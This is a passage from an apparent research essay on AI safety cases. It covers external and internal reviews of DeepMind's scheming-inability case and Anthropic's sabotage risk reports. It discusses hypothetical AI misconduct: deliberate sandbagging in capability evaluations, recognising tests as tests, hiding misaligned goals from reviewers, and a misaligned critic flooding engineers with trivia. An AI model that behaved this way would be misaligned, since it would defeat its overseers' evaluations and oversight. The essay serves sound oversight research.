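The rule discards some real evidence, because ordinary mistakes are less likely when a good critic reports none. A developer could give limited weight to the critic's silence about kinds of flaw that it reliably reports in planted tests, such as wrong version numbers, and no weight to its silence on claims about the model's aims. Having to answer every objection also takes a lot of work if the critic produces long lists, and a misaligned critic could use this to keep engineers busy with trivia.

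The rule is hard to follow because a team that has just answered 50 objections will probably feel safer regardless. It would help to decide, before anyone sees the critic's list, how much human review the case will get.

### Six people and DeepMind's safety case

Knowing what good human reviewers find helps in judging how much an AI critic could contribute. The best public example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers used Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on the draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

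In its 2025 safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. It first claims that, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then uses evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers attacked the first branch with two historical counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without needing stealth, and the ordinary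 controls failed to stop it.

CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. The safety case rests partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike contradicts that claim as written, even though both incidents were accidents and a defender of the case could say that it concerns deliberate sabotage. If an honest mistake can get through the controls, a saboteur might not need to hide very well, because the sabotage could look like another mistake.

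The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are full arguments, with their own evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, they argued that the evaluations can't establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because nothing proves that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. In another, they disputed the comparison between overseeing people and overseeing AI systems, which can work faster and produce more than people can read. In the last, they argued that tests of the finished product are not enough without evidence about the company's processes and organisation, which is required in aviation and nuclear power.

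Barrett and colleagues concluded that the evidence moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved in these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind, and they praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its argument.

### What could an AI critic have found?

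All six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their initial doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience in AI, evaluations and safety assurance noticed more on this first reading.

| Finding | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| The paper never defines severe harm | The text |
| The diagram says the model "could not" cause severe harm, while the abstract says "almost certainly incapable" | The text |
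| The support for the claim about human oversight is labelled "threat modelling and examples" but is only a short paragraph | The text |
| Articles cited in support of the situational awareness claim establish only something weaker | The text and the cited articles |
| CrowdStrike and Knight Capital contradict a premise | The text and general knowledge |
| The possible harm calls for the rigour of a highly critical system | Experience in safety engineering |
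| Product tests need support from evidence about the organisation | Experience in safety engineering |
| Nobody outside can tell who would use the model, or under what oversight | The text to notice the gap, and access to fill it |

Developers could reasonably try an AI critic on the first five findings. The first three require careful reading and comparison, which current models should do well. The CrowdStrike objection is harder because the critic has to connect a premise about human employees with a famous software failure, but making that connection requires no confidential information. A critic could also repeat standard safety engineering advice, though it might be worse at judging which missing documents matter for this system. A fair test would be to give the DeepMind paper to a model trained before the review appeared in April 2026 and compare its findings with the review's.

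A critic that produces a first list of problems in an hour might not save much time, because the reviewers found many of the problems on their first reading and spent much of the remaining time developing them into arguments. It might still add objections that the team missed or had no time for. For example, the reviewers noted at the start that a model might have a partial ability to scheme, but never developed the point.

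Access makes a bigger difference when the flaw is in something the text omits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for the company's human feedback platforms, which contractors use. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk its models had posed that month from very low to low. A critic with only the February report could not have learned from it that the bioweapon filters were off on those platforms.

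### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2025, METR had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers when it assessed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from the alignment tests and evidence about the model's abilities. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, and then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Only one interview had taken place by publication, so this check on the answers was limited.

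One checklist item that turned out to be important was how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic partly relied on. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An AI critic with only the report's text might have asked the same question, but somebody inside the company had to look for the answer. METR's main remaining disagreement was that the model could have learned to reason about misaligned goals almost by instinct, with little sign of it in the written reasoning.

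METR's 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report involved more than two dozen questions. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little convincing evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR then became slightly less worried about that ability but expected more undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

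A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was the most critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on the survey mentioned earlier, in which five of 16 staff first answered that it was likely or already possible that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic contacted those five, and four changed their answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the response as a no, which brought the total to zero out of 16. The lowest answer available was also "<50% chance", so someone who thought the probability was 40 per cent would have chosen the most reassuring answer.

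| Document | Change after METR's comments | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Report on Opus 4.6 | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Section on automated research | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |

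METR accepted the conclusion about automated research partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have this kind of evidence about that model.

The people who do these reviews don't need to trust the subject model, so the reviews avoid the circularity. They take weeks of expert time and require the developer's cooperation. METR also had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't, and its only request led METR to reword one minor point. METR wants future agreements to limit this control to the redaction of sensitive information. The companies that took part in METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no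 right to approve publication, though METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 report in parallel with METR. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that the team had access to all the same information as the authors, checked the facts and analysed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic said that it largely accepted both reviews, though not every concern in them. It also said that the exercise led it to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

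An internal team avoids the confidentiality problem and can ask colleagues questions that an outsider wouldn't know to ask. Its members share an employer with the people who wrote the safety case, which is an ordinary conflict of interest but doesn't make the review circular.

### Did the reviewers use AI, and would they have to say so?

None of METR's three reviews mentions using AI to look for problems. The DeepMind review has a section on language models, but it says only that "any use" of generative AI followed ethical guidelines for academic research. A reader can't tell whether a model suggested some of the defeaters or the team used no AI at all.

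Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is more open about it. The report includes an official review by Claude, according to Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review raised at least one substantial concern, that a company that knows what it will measure may train its models to do well on those measures. Anthropic should answer this concern whatever Claude's motives were. Zvi also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so. Claude's review can add objections, but it can't replace outside reviewers.

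It is unclear whether any law, industry code or safety standard requires developers to disclose the use of AI in a safety case. The "who" entry on a Defeater Card is a voluntary measure proposed by researchers. A useful disclosure rule would cover the evidence and the drafting as well as the defeaters. It would require developers to name each model involved, say how it is related to the subject model, and state what people checked afterwards. The DeepMind review would have needed only one sentence saying which model the team had used and for what, or that it had used none.
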